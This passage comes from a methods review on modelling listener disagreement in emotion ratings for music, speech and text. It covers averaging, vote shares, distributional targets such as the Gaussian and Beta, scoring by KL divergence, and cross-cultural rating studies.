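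The argument for averaging emotion ratings is similar. Suppose each rating is a value that everyone shares for the song plus an error that is independent from one listener to the next. Call the variance of the shared values across songs $V_s$ and the variance of the errors $V_e$. The reliability of one rating is the shared part of the total variance, $r = V_s/(V_s+V_e)$. Averaging $k$ ratings leaves the shared value alone but divides the error variance by $k$, so the reliability becomes

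$$R_k = \frac{V_s}{V_s + V_e/k}.$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula in another form. In the earlier example, a single rating had a reliability of 0.1 and the mean of ten had 0.53, so the correlation between the recorded rating and the shared value rises from 0.32 with one listener to 0.73 with ten. Averaging is a simple step that gives a large improvement to a developer who can't afford many ratings per song.

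Bruder and colleagues describe an earlier study of pop singing in which listeners agreed very little on how much they liked the voices (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16). Even so, the average ratings of a German group and an American group were highly correlated, so the averages reflected something about the voices that carried over to new listeners in another country.

### When listeners form camps

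Averaging is justified if a listener's departure from the mean is an error that she wouldn't repeat. Suppose the ten listeners rate the waltz again every week for a year. Their original ratings are consistent with either of two outcomes. In the first, each listener gives it 8 in some weeks and 2 in others, averaging about 5, so the mean is a fair summary of how each person hears the waltz. In the second, the same five people give it 8 every week and the other five always give it 2. The mean is still 5, but it is three points away from everyone's settled view.

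Recruiting more people doesn't help in the second version, because even a very precise mean from a thousand listeners would match nobody's rating. The mean also depends on who takes part. If a share $p$ of the listeners belong to the camp that hears a lively dance, the mean is $2 + 6p$. The target would be 6.8 at a dance school where 80% of people belong to that camp, and 3.2 in a group where 20% do. The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't reveal the camps, because averaging shrinks lasting differences between listeners at the same rate as their passing errors.

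People's departures from the average tend to repeat. Bruder and colleagues, for example, found that most of the stable variation in liking for voices is private taste. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) gives another example, using text. Its 72 participants imagined everyday emotional situations and rated each on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was. When the researchers split each person's situations into two random halves, individual differences in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.66. Independent errors would give a correlation near 0. Some people's habit of choosing high numbers could also raise the correlation, so it may overstate how differently people saw the situations.

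A clear pattern in the averages doesn't show that individuals agree. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* used clips generated from the prompts "sweet", "sour", "bitter" and "salty". Italy had the lowest agreement of any country, but its average ratings came closest to the intended tastes. Some labels based on the highest average also depended on which raters were sampled. About ten people rated each clip, and when the researchers repeatedly resampled those raters, the top-rated taste changed more than half the time for nine of the 100 clips.

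### Five listeners and an intended emotion

Researchers can compare listeners' ratings of acted speech with the emotion the actor was asked to express, which they can rarely do with music. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) analysed Emozionalmente, a collection of 6,902 short recordings in Italian. Speakers acted one of seven emotions, and five listeners per recording named the emotion they heard. Individual judgements matched the intended emotion 66.4% of the time, while the emotion with the most votes matched it for 79.1% of recordings.

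Combining votes removed some errors, but fewer than it would have if the errors had been independent. If every listener had a 66.4% chance of recognising the emotion in every recording, and mistakes were spread evenly over the other six emotions, the plurality of five listeners would match the intended emotion about 92% of the time. The actual plurality matched less often because some recordings were harder than others and listeners tended to make the same mistakes about them, especially confusing fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness. If most people hear a frightened voice as sad, adding more listeners makes the plurality more likely to be "sad".

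The plurality was much less trustworthy when the vote was close:

| How the five votes fell | Recordings | Winner matched the intended emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 1,792 | 100% |
| Four agreed | 1,909 | 87% |
| Three agreed | 2,070 | 66% |
| Two agreed, no tie | 416 | 48% |
| Tie | 715 | 60% |

A dataset that lists only the winning emotion treats all five rows alike. In a tie, the winner was whichever emotion came first in a fixed list.

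Giordano and colleagues also trained small classifiers on top of existing speech models. They scored each classifier by the share of recordings of each emotion that it identified correctly, averaged over the seven emotions. The best model for predicting the intended emotion scored 0.825, and the best for predicting the plurality scored 0.746. This gap seems to come mainly from the reference label, because the training label made little difference when all the models were scored against the plurality. Averaged over nine setups, models trained on intended emotions scored 0.739, and those trained on the plurality scored 0.731. The plurality is harder to predict partly because the winning emotion is sometimes nearly arbitrary. Models trained on the plurality predicted it correctly for 92% of unanimous recordings but only 48% of ties.

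Models trained on vote shares scored 0.736 against the plurality, about the same as the others, but their probabilities were closer to the actual votes. Training on vote shares reduced the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the votes, from 0.236 to 0.162. This fits Cheng and colleagues' theory, in which a model trained on majority labels can pick the right winner and still give the wrong probabilities. An evaluation that counts only correct winners won't detect this problem. When votes are tied, it can even penalize the better model, which may divide its probability correctly between two joint winners and still be marked wrong because its top choice isn't the one the fixed list favoured.

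The intended emotion isn't always the correct answer, because an actor who tries to sound frightened may sound sad instead, and a listener who hears sadness is then right. The intended emotion is the right reference for an archive of performances, but listeners' votes are better for predicting how people will respond to a recording. Most music emotion datasets don't record the intended emotion, so a developer can't check whether averaging has moved the ratings closer to it.

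### Beating people at predicting the consensus

Researchers sometimes report that a model predicts the consensus better than most people do. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 555 Americans rated how appropriate actions were in different settings, such as laughing at a job interview, from 0 to 9. Each of the 555 combinations of action and setting received about 40 ratings. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, estimated the average ratings with a typical error of 0.68, closer than any participant's own ratings. Three models from later that year were each closer than at least 96% of participants.

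The waltz shows how much of such a result can come from the test itself. A model that answers 5 matches the consensus perfectly, while every listener misses it by three points, so the model outscores all ten people with an answer none of them would accept. People would be at a disadvantage even if they weren't divided into camps. A listener's rating reflects her own taste and her errors of the moment, which averaging mostly removes. She could know exactly what the group thinks and still score worse than the model, because she wasn't asked to predict the group's rating.

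Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that they asked the models to estimate the average rating but asked the participants for their own ratings. They defend the comparison by arguing that judging appropriateness already means estimating a shared norm. This is plausible for shouting in church, where appropriateness depends largely on what other people accept. The argument may hold to some extent for perceived emotion in music, since a listener who calls a march triumphant probably expects others to hear it that way. It doesn't hold for felt emotion, because someone who reports that a song makes her sad isn't estimating anything about other people. A fairer test, which Strimling and colleagues suggest for future work, would ask people to predict the average too.

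The way researchers construct the consensus can put people at a further disadvantage. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had three people label each of 58,000 Reddit comments with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". If no two of them shared a label, two more people labelled the comment. The researchers released all the labels, but trained and tested their model only on those that at least two people had chosen. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski gives the example of "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people labelled this comment. Approval was the only emotion that more than one of them chose, so it became the consensus even though three of the five hadn't chosen it.

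Kucharski compared individual annotators with this consensus and found that the original model, with a score of 0.46 out of 1, did better than 87% of them. An annotator who read gratitude in the comment counts as wrong because nobody else chose the same word. In Kucharski's view, the model has at best learned "the aggregation rule that the researchers applied". That can be useful to someone who needs to sort a million comments as this panel would have, but it isn't evidence that the model understands emotion better than the annotators. Similarly, a model that predicts DEAM's averages well may be a poor guide to any one listener. Reward models that learn from pairwise choices also combine different people's judgements, though through votes rather than average ratings.

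### Removing noise first

Some disagreement isn't worth preserving. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, accept that differences over subjective questions carry information, but argue that researchers should first use better annotation practices to remove differences caused by the task. They recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and small pilot studies. After a pilot, researchers should check whether each disagreement could be settled by a clearer task or depends on personal judgement.

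Agreement among DEAM's raters rose in 2015 after Aljanaki and colleagues changed their procedure, which gives this advice some support, although the songs changed too. Cleaning matters even more to a developer who wants to keep the disagreement. Suppose every attentive listener gives a song 8, but a fifth of the participants click at random. The average falls only modestly, to about 7.4, but a model of the full spread of ratings would wrongly learn that some people hear the song as bleak.

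Researchers can also pursue agreement too far. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence whose definitions were so detailed that its annotators agreed closely. But the definitions also put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do. A music researcher could get near-perfect agreement by telling listeners to rate every song in a minor key below 4, but the ratings would then reflect the instructions instead of the listeners' own judgments.

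In the study of taste and music, participants in Japan gave an average rating of 2.69 on a five-point scale, while those in Argentina and Italy averaged just under 2. The researchers rescaled each rating relative to that person's own mean and spread to remove any habit of giving high or low numbers. Differences in how listeners matched tastes to clips were just as strong afterwards. People in Italy and Japan mostly called the rough, dissonant clips sour, and people in Argentina mostly called them bitter. Averaging over all three countries would tend to give such a clip moderate ratings for both sourness and bitterness, and the sourness rating would depend on how many Argentines took part.

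## Predicting the whole spread of ratings

A model could learn what share of listeners gives each rating instead of the average rating. For the waltz that half the listeners rate 2 and half rate 8, it would learn two equal shares. A playlist system could use those shares to estimate how many people in a new audience would find the waltz cheerful. Some of Giordano and colleagues' speech models already learned such shares for emotion words. The shares are harder to learn for numerical ratings, because a spread of numbers can take many shapes and most songs have only a few ratings to estimate it from.

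### Histograms, Gaussians and Betas

The most direct target is a histogram, which lists the share of listeners who gave each rating. The waltz has 50% at 2 and 50% at 8. When listeners choose words instead of numbers, these shares are called soft labels. *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022), which deals with speech, gives the example of three annotators who label a recording A, A and B. The soft label is 67% A and 33% B, while the majority label is A. The paper treats the three labels as a sample from an unobserved true distribution, so the 67% is only a rough estimate based on three votes.

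A histogram can take any shape, but it requires estimating the share of ratings in each bin, and there are many more bins when it covers valence and arousal together. Lin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Emotion as a Distribution*, trained a model of emotion in speech and text to spread its probability over a 9 × 9 grid of valence and arousal. Ten raters would leave most of the 81 cells empty. As the training target, Lin and colleagues instead used a bell-shaped hump centred on the average rating, with the same width for every recording. The grid targets therefore contained no information about which recordings were more divisive, although the model's output looks like a spread of opinion. More spread-out predictions were weakly associated with disagreement over emotion words, but not with the spread of the numerical ratings.

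A Gaussian, or bell curve, needs only a mean and a standard deviation. For the waltz these are 5 and 3. The curve peaks at 5, a rating that nobody gave, and puts 18% of its probability below 1 or above 9, outside the rating scale.

A Beta distribution stays on the scale because it covers only the range from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, here called $a$ and $b$, and can be humped, lopsided or U-shaped. Pinitas and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, find the parameters by moment matching, which means choosing the Beta curve that has the same mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ as the ratings:

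$$\phi = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma^2} - 1, \qquad a = \mu\phi, \qquad b = (1-\mu)\phi.$$

Subtracting 1 from each of the waltz's ratings and dividing by 8 turns the 2s into 0.125 and the 8s into 0.875. The mean is then 0.5 and the variance 0.141, so $\phi$ is 0.78 and both parameters are about 0.39. The curve is U-shaped when both are below 1, so this target captures the split among listeners, but its peaks are at the ends of the scale, not at 2 and 8. The table shows each curve rounded to whole ratings, with anything off the scale counted at the nearest end. The rest of each curve falls at 3 and 7.

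| | 2 or 8 | 4, 5 or 6 | 1 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten listeners | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian | 16% | 38% | 24% |
| Beta | 23% | 21% | 40% |

Moment matching can also produce a U shape when the ratings don't have one. Suppose 32 people rate another song, and 9 answer 1, 14 answer 5 and 9 answer 9. The mean is again 5 and the standard deviation again 3, so moment matching gives the same U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at the song's most common rating. A mixture of two Gaussians, one centered near 2 and one near 8, would fit the waltz well, and Bishop designed mixture density networks to produce this kind of output. However, the mixture has five parameters, which are hard to estimate from ten ratings.

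### Scoring a predicted distribution

The usual penalty for a predicted distribution is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $h_k$ is the share of listeners who gave rating $k$ and $p_k$ is the predicted share, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, p) = \sum_k h_k \ln\frac{h_k}{p_k}.$$

The penalty is 0 for a perfect match and grows when the prediction assigns little probability to ratings that people gave. For the waltz, only the ratings 2 and 8 count. The Gaussian assigns each of them about 8%, for a penalty of 1.82, and the Beta assigns each 11.5%, for a penalty of 1.47. A flat prediction, with one ninth of the probability at every rating, has a penalty of 1.50, so it does better than a Gaussian with exactly the right mean and standard deviation and barely worse than the Beta.

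The Brier score is a common alternative. With both penalties, no prediction does better on average than the true distribution. But neither takes account of the order of the ratings. A prediction of half 3s and half 7s is nearly right about the waltz, yet its KL divergence is infinite because it gives no probability to 2 or 8. Lin and colleagues tried a penalty based on distance instead, and it tended to push all the probability into a single cell. This is expected, because they measured distance to the average rating, which is smallest when all the probability is at that point. Measuring the distance to the full set of ratings would avoid that problem.

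A good average score doesn't show that a model can predict which songs divide people. One way to check is to compare the entropy of the predictions with that of the ratings. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and highest when every answer is equally likely. If a model's entropy is high for the songs that listeners disagreed about and low for the rest, it has learned which songs divide people. Entropy works better for words than for numbers because it ignores how far apart the ratings are. For example, the waltz has the same entropy as a song that half the listeners rate 5 and half rate 6.

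When a model predicts the mean and standard deviation of each song's ratings, researchers can score the two separately. A common measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation between songs that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the overall average for every song scores about 0, and worse predictions score below 0.

### Early probabilistic models of music

Music researchers were predicting distributions more than a decade ago. Wang, Yang and Wang (2018), in *Affective Music Information Retrieval*, describe two early approaches. One divided the valence-arousal plane into a grid and trained a separate model for each cell. The other trained a separate model for each parameter of a two-dimensional Gaussian. Wang and colleagues' own method, acoustic emotion Gaussians, first calculates how much of each of 128 or 256 typical sound patterns a clip contains. Each pattern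 has a Gaussian on the valence-arousal plane, and the prediction is a mixture of these Gaussians, weighted by the amount of each pattern in the clip. The mixture can have several peaks, but in the evaluation the researchers merged it into a single Gaussian. They concede that a single Gaussian is inadequate for music with two-peaked responses.

The test used AMG1608, a dataset of 1,608 clips with 15 to 32 listeners each. A baseline that predicted the same Gaussian for every clip had an average KL divergence of 1.22, and the new method reduced it to 0.70. KL divergence can fall when only the predicted mean improves, so this reduction alone doesn't show that the method predicts disagreement better. The average distance between the predicted mean and the listeners' mean did fall, from 0.41 to 0.29. A better baseline for judging the spread would combine the new method's predicted means with one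 fixed spread for all clips.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to ratings far from a clip's average, in case the annotators were unreliable. This improved the KL score, but it may also discount attentive listeners, as may Koh and colleagues' check on outlying raters.

Early results also suggested that the number of raters matters. For *A Comparative Study of Collaborative vs. Traditional Musical Mood Annotation* (2011), Speck, Schmidt and colleagues collected second-by-second ratings of 240 clips from paid workers and compared them with ratings from an online game. Models trained on the workers' ratings predicted the mean only slightly better but had significantly better KL scores. The researchers attributed this to the workers having provided more ratings for each second of music.

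### Five attempts on DEAM

Most of the neural networks that replaced these models predict only averages. Watcharasupat, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation in the Real World*, tested whether such a network could also predict the spread. They used DEAM's overall ratings of 1,744 excerpts, each with at least ten raters, and converted the scale of 1 to 9 into one of −0.8 to 0.8, so that one original point became 0.2. Almost half of the standard deviations were above 0.3, or 1.5 original points, and the largest were around 0.5. The waltz's would be 0.6, so few if any of DEAM's songs divide listeners as sharply.

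The researchers ran each excerpt through MusicFM, a large model trained on unlabelled music, and left that model unchanged. They then trained a small network on its output to predict valence and arousal. Two of their five methods used the recorded spread as a training target. The simpler one added the squared error in the mean to the squared error in the variance:

$$(\hat\mu - \mu)^2 + (\hat\sigma^2 - \sigma^2)^2,$$

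where the hats mark predictions. The other treated the prediction and the recorded ratings as two Gaussians and minimised the KL divergence between them.

The remaining three methods used only the mean rating as a target. In one, the network output a mean and a standard deviation and was trained with a penalty called negative log-likelihood. Predicting a larger standard deviation reduced the penalty for an error in the mean but added a penalty of its own. Another method trained the same network several times from different random starting points and used the variation between the predictions as the spread. The last, Monte Carlo dropout, trained one network and ran it many times with randomly chosen units switched off.

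These three methods measure a model's uncertainty about the average rating, not how much listeners disagree. The waltz's average is 5. If a network has learned this well, its error is small, its retrained copies all predict 5, and switching off a few units barely changes its prediction. All three methods would then give a small spread for a song whose listeners are six points apart. More data would make this worse by further reducing uncertainty about the average. Watcharasupat and colleagues included two of these methods partly to see whether the two kinds of uncertainty were related.

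| Method | Mean: $R^2$, valence / arousal | Standard deviation: correlation, valence / arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, with recorded spread | 0.59 / 0.62 | −0.16 / −0.15 |
| KL divergence, with recorded spread | 0.55 / 0.62 | −0.12 / −0.17 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.61 / 0.61 | −0.07 / −0.08 |
| Random starting points | 0.59 / 0.62 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | – | 0.01 / −0.01 |

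The networks predicted the mean fairly well, but for the standard deviation, $R^2$ was far below zero with every method, so predicting the average spread for every song would have been more accurate. The two methods that trained on the recorded spread got its overall scale right, but their predictions varied with no useful relation to the real values. $R^2$ is −1 when predictions vary as much as the true values but are unrelated to them, so guesses that vary from song to song can produce a very negative score. The correlations are better evidence that the networks found no signal, since a constant error or a wrong scale doesn't affect them.

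Watcharasupat and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few songs or too few ratings per song, or that the task may have been too ill-defined. They also wonder whether MusicFM discards the information needed to identify divisive songs. The penalties may have contributed too. In the squared-error method, errors in the mean are typically several times as large as errors in the variance, and squaring widens the gap, so improving the mean lowers the penalty much more than improving the variance does. The KL formula as printed differs from the textbook one and would raise the predicted spread for songs whose mean is hard to predict, but the squared-error method doesn't have that problem and did no better.

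The paper leaves out an obvious method, which is to train on each listener's rating separately, still with the negative log-likelihood penalty. For the waltz, the penalty would then be lowest at a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, because the standard deviation would be fitted to the listeners' distances from the mean. The Gaussian would still have the wrong shape, but its width would match the spread of their ratings.

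### How much of the target is sampling error

DEAM's recorded spreads are themselves estimates. If a different ten people had rated a song, its standard deviation would have been different. For roughly bell-shaped ratings, the typical error in a standard deviation from $n$ raters is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}.$$

With a true spread of 0.3 and ten raters, the standard error of a recorded spread is about 0.07. If all 1,744 songs had a true spread of 0.3, chance alone would put about 44% of the recorded spreads above 0.3 and make the largest about 0.54. Watcharasupat and colleagues describe a similar pattern, with almost half above 0.3 and a maximum of around 0.5. Their description is therefore compatible with all of DEAM's songs having the same true spread, though songs with moderately different spreads could produce similar figures.

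The mean of ten ratings has a slightly larger error, about 0.09, but songs differ much more in their means than in their spreads. Most means lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so the error is small by comparison. The error in the spread may be as large as the differences between songs that a model is supposed to learn. If the recorded spreads had a standard deviation of 0.08 across songs, for example, their variance would be 0.0064, and sampling error would account for 0.005 of it. Even a model that predicted every song's true spread exactly would then have an $R^2$ of only about 0.22.

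Sampling error can't explain the whole failure. When a target contains random error, a sensible model should predict something close to the average, which gives an $R^2$ near 0. The networks did much worse, which suggests they fitted noise in the roughly 1,200 training songs. The negative correlations are also a little strange, because with about 260 test songs, a correlation due to chance would usually fall within about 0.12 of zero. Both methods that trained on the spread reached or passed that limit. The researchers repeated their training with 15 random seeds but always tested on the same songs, so the cause could be something peculiar to that set.

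DEAM's raw ratings would allow a more direct test. A researcher could calculate split-half reliability for the songs' spreads instead of their averages. If that reliability is close to zero, a model has nothing to learn about spread from these data.

Some text datasets have many more ratings per item, and training on all of them can help models predict disagreement. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Models trained on the full vote shares predicted the votes more closely than models trained on majority labels, with a KL divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.23. The correlation between predicted and actual entropy was also higher, at 0.64 compared with 0.49.

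Kohli then trained models on random subsets of the annotators. With about ten annotators per item, the models achieved 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in KL divergence. They needed more annotators to learn which items were contested, and the entropy correlation levelled off only at 20 to 50. This is because a few annotators are enough to estimate the share of the most popular label, which has the most influence on KL divergence, while estimating the smaller shares takes more. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) likewise found that going beyond about 20 annotators per item did little to improve estimates of how polarised annotators were, though some error remained even with far more.

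Kohli also tested label smoothing, a simple substitute that takes a little probability from the majority label and shares it equally among all the labels. It made the models less overconfident and reduced KL divergence, but the entropy correlation never rose above 0.49. Smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every item, so it contains no information about which items annotators disagree on more. Lin and colleagues' fixed-width hump has the same weakness. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), majority labels and label smoothing were also substantially worse than vote shares, but labels drawn at random from the annotators did about as well as vote shares. A developer who has individual ratings may therefore not need to convert them to vote shares first.

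DEAM's typical ten raters per song would be enough by Kohli's first measure and too few by the second. Kohli's numbers may not apply exactly to DEAM, because a nine-point scale has more shares to estimate than three labels do. By the formula above, halving the error in DEAM's spreads would take about 37 raters per song.

### Emotion on video

Too few raters can't be the only obstacle, because another study had some success with only three. Pinitas and Maglogiannis trained small networks to predict valence and arousal in recordings of people. One of their two datasets, SEWA, has three annotators and shows people discussing advertisements over video chat. The other, RECOLA, has six and shows people working together remotely on a task. The networks predicted the mean and standard deviation of the ratings for each three-second window. The researchers converted these to a Beta distribution and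 scored both predictions by concordance.

On SEWA, networks that used video had a concordance of 0.73 to 0.80 for the mean and 0.50 to 0.65 for the standard deviation. With sound alone, both were close to 0. On RECOLA, concordance for the standard deviation was at most 0.07 for arousal and 0.28 for valence. The networks also predicted the mean less well on RECOLA, with a concordance of at most 0.24 for arousal and 0.54 for valence.

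The SEWA result is surprising, since a standard deviation from three ratings has a typical error of about half its own size. One possible explanation is that the targets reflect the habits of particular annotators. If the same three people rated many recordings, and one of them always reacted more strongly to smiles, the ratings would spread out whenever someone smiled. A network could learn this pattern without learning how a wider public would disagree. DEAM's raters changed from song to song, which would hide such habits. But RECOLA's six experts also rated the same recordings, so having fixed annotators isn't enough for a network to predict the spread well.

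The mean may also partly predict the spread. Ratings near the end of a scale can't spread far, because there is no room on one side. If annotators leave the controls near the middle when a face is neutral, they will agree most then, and a network could predict much of the spread from how expressive the face is. Checking this would only require predicting the standard deviation from the mean alone and comparing the results with the network's.

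Pinitas and Maglogiannis also report that their predicted Beta curves were much closer to the "true" curves than to a flat distribution. But the "true" curves were Betas fitted to the recorded mean and standard deviation, so this comparison can't show whether annotators' ratings follow a Beta shape. For arousal on RECOLA, the networks could barely predict the spread, yet KL divergence from the fitted curves was 0.62 to 0.78, lower than some of the SEWA results. The researchers acknowledge that a Beta can't represent more complicated patterns, such as those that arise when groups interpret the same behaviour differently.

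### Contested comments

With text, researchers can look separately at the items people disagree about. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and they disagreed about 34% of them. The researchers trained two Arabic language models on majority labels and on vote shares. They measured each prediction's distance from the votes as twice the gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes.

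Training on vote shares left the majority decisions about as accurate as before and reduced the average distance between predictions and votes from 0.51 to 0.49 over the three dialects. The average changed little because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Predictions moved closer to the votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but further away on unanimous comments in six.

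A model can produce this pattern just by becoming less confident about everything. Suppose all three annotators call one comment sexist, and two of them call another sexist. A model that predicts 95% for both has distances of 0.10 and 0.57. If it lowers both predictions to 75%, the distances become 0.50 and 0.17. The average is 0.33 either way, and the model hasn't learned which comment is contested in either case.

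Bazaid and Zubiaga tested that ability by pairing random contested comments with random unanimous ones and measuring how often a model's prediction was closer to 50% for the contested comment. Guessing would succeed half the time. The models trained on vote shares succeeded 60% to 66% of the time, usually a little more often than those trained on majority labels. A simple model based on word counts did so 59% to 60% of the time. The researchers also prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to estimate how many of the three annotators had said yes. Its estimates were closer to the vote shares than the trained models' predictions on three of four test sets, but it identified the contested comment only 54% to 62% of the time.

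Some of this difficulty again comes from having few annotators. If 20% of a dialect's speakers would call a comment sexist, three speakers chosen at random would still be unanimous 52% of the time, so many divisive comments would appear uncontested in the data. Careless annotation can create the opposite error. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), three people labelled emotions in sentences from *The Old Man and the Sea*, but one of them labelled only about a tenth of the sentences. Counting her blanks as "no emotion" would have made most of the book appear contested. Ohman and Koufakou treated the blanks as missing, and found that vote shares then gave predictions that better reflected the annotators' variance, although hard labels could score better on picking the right emotions.

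Of the models Bazaid and Zubiaga trained, those with a separate output for each annotator came closest to the vote shares on average. They predicted how each of the three annotators would label a comment, then counted the predicted votes. They were no better overall at finding contested comments, but their predictions kept track of who disagreed. A histogram, Gaussian or Beta distribution leaves out that information.

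## Modelling groups of listeners and single listeners

A model can predict exactly how many people find the waltz cheerful without being able to predict whether Ben does. If listeners are evenly split, a guess about Ben based on that split is no better than a coin toss. A better guess requires information about Ben, which could be a group he belongs to, such as his country or first language, or his ratings of other songs. Group information is easier to collect because it takes only one question, but it only helps if people in the same group hear music alike.

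In the earlier equation for a rating, $d_{ij}$ was listener $j$'s particular response to song $i$. If $c$ is the listener's group, this response splits into two parts:

$$d_{ij} = g_{ic} + h_{ij}.$$

Here $g_{ic}$ is the group's average departure from how everyone hears the song, and $h_{ij}$ is the individual listener's remaining departure. A group model can only learn $g_{ic}$. Suppose 60% of listeners in one country find the waltz cheerful, compared with 40% in another country of the same size. Even with this large difference between countries, guessing from a listener's country is right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% without knowing the country.

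### How much a listener's country explains

GlobalMood allows a direct test because people in five countries rated the same music. Lee and colleagues took 20 songs from the charts of each of 59 countries and left out any song that had charted in more than one country. Participants in the United States, France, Mexico, South Korea and Egypt rated each excerpt on their own country's emotion terms. Each song received about eight ratings per term in each country.

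The researchers compared agreement within and between countries for six terms that exist in most of the languages. They measured agreement within a country by the split-half reliability of its average ratings, and agreement between two countries by the correlation between their averages. If nationality made no difference, the two figures would be about equal, because a foreign panel would match a country's average about as well as a second panel from the same country.

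| Term | Within countries (interval) | Between countries (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.49 (0.38–0.57) | 0.52 (0.49–0.55) |
| Fun | 0.44 (0.27–0.54) | 0.46 (0.39–0.53) |
| Love | 0.47 (0.33–0.66) | 0.44 (0.41–0.47) |
| Sad | 0.43 (0.32–0.58) | 0.41 (0.37–0.45) |
| Rhythmic | 0.43 (0.25–0.53) | 0.38 (0.30–0.45) |
| Happy | 0.45 (0.24–0.59) | 0.37 (0.28–0.45) |

The results for "calm" show no sign that country matters. "Happy" has the largest gap, which Lee and colleagues call considerable, but its intervals overlap so much that the true gap could be zero. If the estimates are right, dividing 0.37 by 0.45 removes the noise from small panels and gives a correlation of about 0.82 between countries' underlying averages. Countries would then rank songs by happiness in similar but not identical ways. Some of the difference could also come from the words rather than from how people hear the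 music, since the Korean term for "happy" may cover a slightly different range of feelings.

Country explains even less about individuals. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.45 with eight raters means that two people in the same country typically correlate at only about 0.09 in how happy they find the songs, while two people in different countries would correlate at about 0.07. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore between people in the same country, though the ratings also reflect carelessness and personal habits in using the scale.

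*Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions* (Yurdum, Simson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger study of felt emotion. In an online music game in English, 124,394 people in 189 countries heard Western hits and unfamiliar songs from mostly small-scale societies, and rated how strongly each excerpt made them feel emotions from the Geneva scale. The researchers reduced these ratings to valence and arousal. For the hits, the variance between listeners within a country was 12 times the variance between countries for valence and 10 times for arousal. For the unfamiliar songs, the ratios were 33 and 27.

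These ratios compare only people's general tendencies to rate high or low, the $p_j$ of the earlier equation, and not their responses to particular songs. This is because the statistical model has one adjustment for each country, listener and song, which raises or lowers all of its ratings. If Brazilians felt happier than others during one song and sadder during another, the two effects would cancel out. A separate analysis compared countries song by song. The median correlation between their average ratings was 0.70 for valence and 0.93 for arousal for the hits, and above 0.9 for both for the unfamiliar songs.

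Even these correlations may be too high, because each player rated only a few songs and emotions and the researchers filled in the missing ratings statistically. Without this step, the median correlation over nine emotions was 0.39 for the hits and 0.62 for the unfamiliar songs. Correcting for sampling noise raised the 0.62 to 0.77. Yurdum and colleagues also acknowledge that the game may have missed some cultural differences because it left out people who don't read English.

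Agreement was higher for music that almost nobody knew, which suggests that some differences between countries come from familiarity. *Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?* (2025) is consistent with this, since its raters in Brazil, South Korea and the United States agreed with their compatriots more about songs from their own country than about foreign ones. If people learn shared conventions for the music they grow up with, knowing a listener's country would help most in predicting their ratings of songs that are well known there and unfamiliar elsewhere.

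### Training on ratings from several countries

Lee and colleagues also tested whether GlobalMood's ratings could improve CLAP, a model that places sounds and texts in a shared space. How close a song is to the word "calm" in that space can serve as a prediction of how calm listeners will rate it. Before fine-tuning, CLAP's predictions correlated with listeners' average ratings at 0.08. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 songs with emotion terms in their original languages, and the correlation on the other 180 songs rose to 0.31. The gain was largest for Arabic, from 0.11 to 0.46, and smallest for French, from 0.07 to 0.17. When they first had a language model translate all the terms into English, the correlation after fine-tuning was only 0.13.

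Lee and colleagues conclude that the gain came from culturally specific information, not just more data. A simpler explanation is that CLAP handled Arabic poorly and the Egyptian ratings improved its vocabulary. It could have learned from them what the Arabic word for "sad" means, even if Egyptians heard the songs exactly as Americans do. The intervals for the two versions also overlap (0.19 to 0.44 with the original terms, −0.05 to 0.32 with translations). A better test would hold the words constant and change the raters, for example by checking whether Egyptians' ratings predict other Egyptians' ratings better than Americans' ratings do.

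Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, reached 0.50 without fine-tuning when the researchers prompted it in each language. This was about as high as the agreement between two halves of the human raters, and showing the model ten human-rated examples didn't improve its result. A developer who only wants a country's average may therefore gain little from training a separate model for that country.

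### Listeners who understand the words

Some ways of grouping listeners may explain their disagreement better than nationality does. In *Joyful for you and tender for us*, Gómez-Cañón, Cano and colleagues (2020) asked 126 people to rate 22 fragments of mostly pop and rock music for 11 perceived emotions, which produced over 30,000 annotations. The surveys were in Spanish, English, German and Mandarin. For each fragment, participants also reported whether they knew it, liked it and understood the lyrics.

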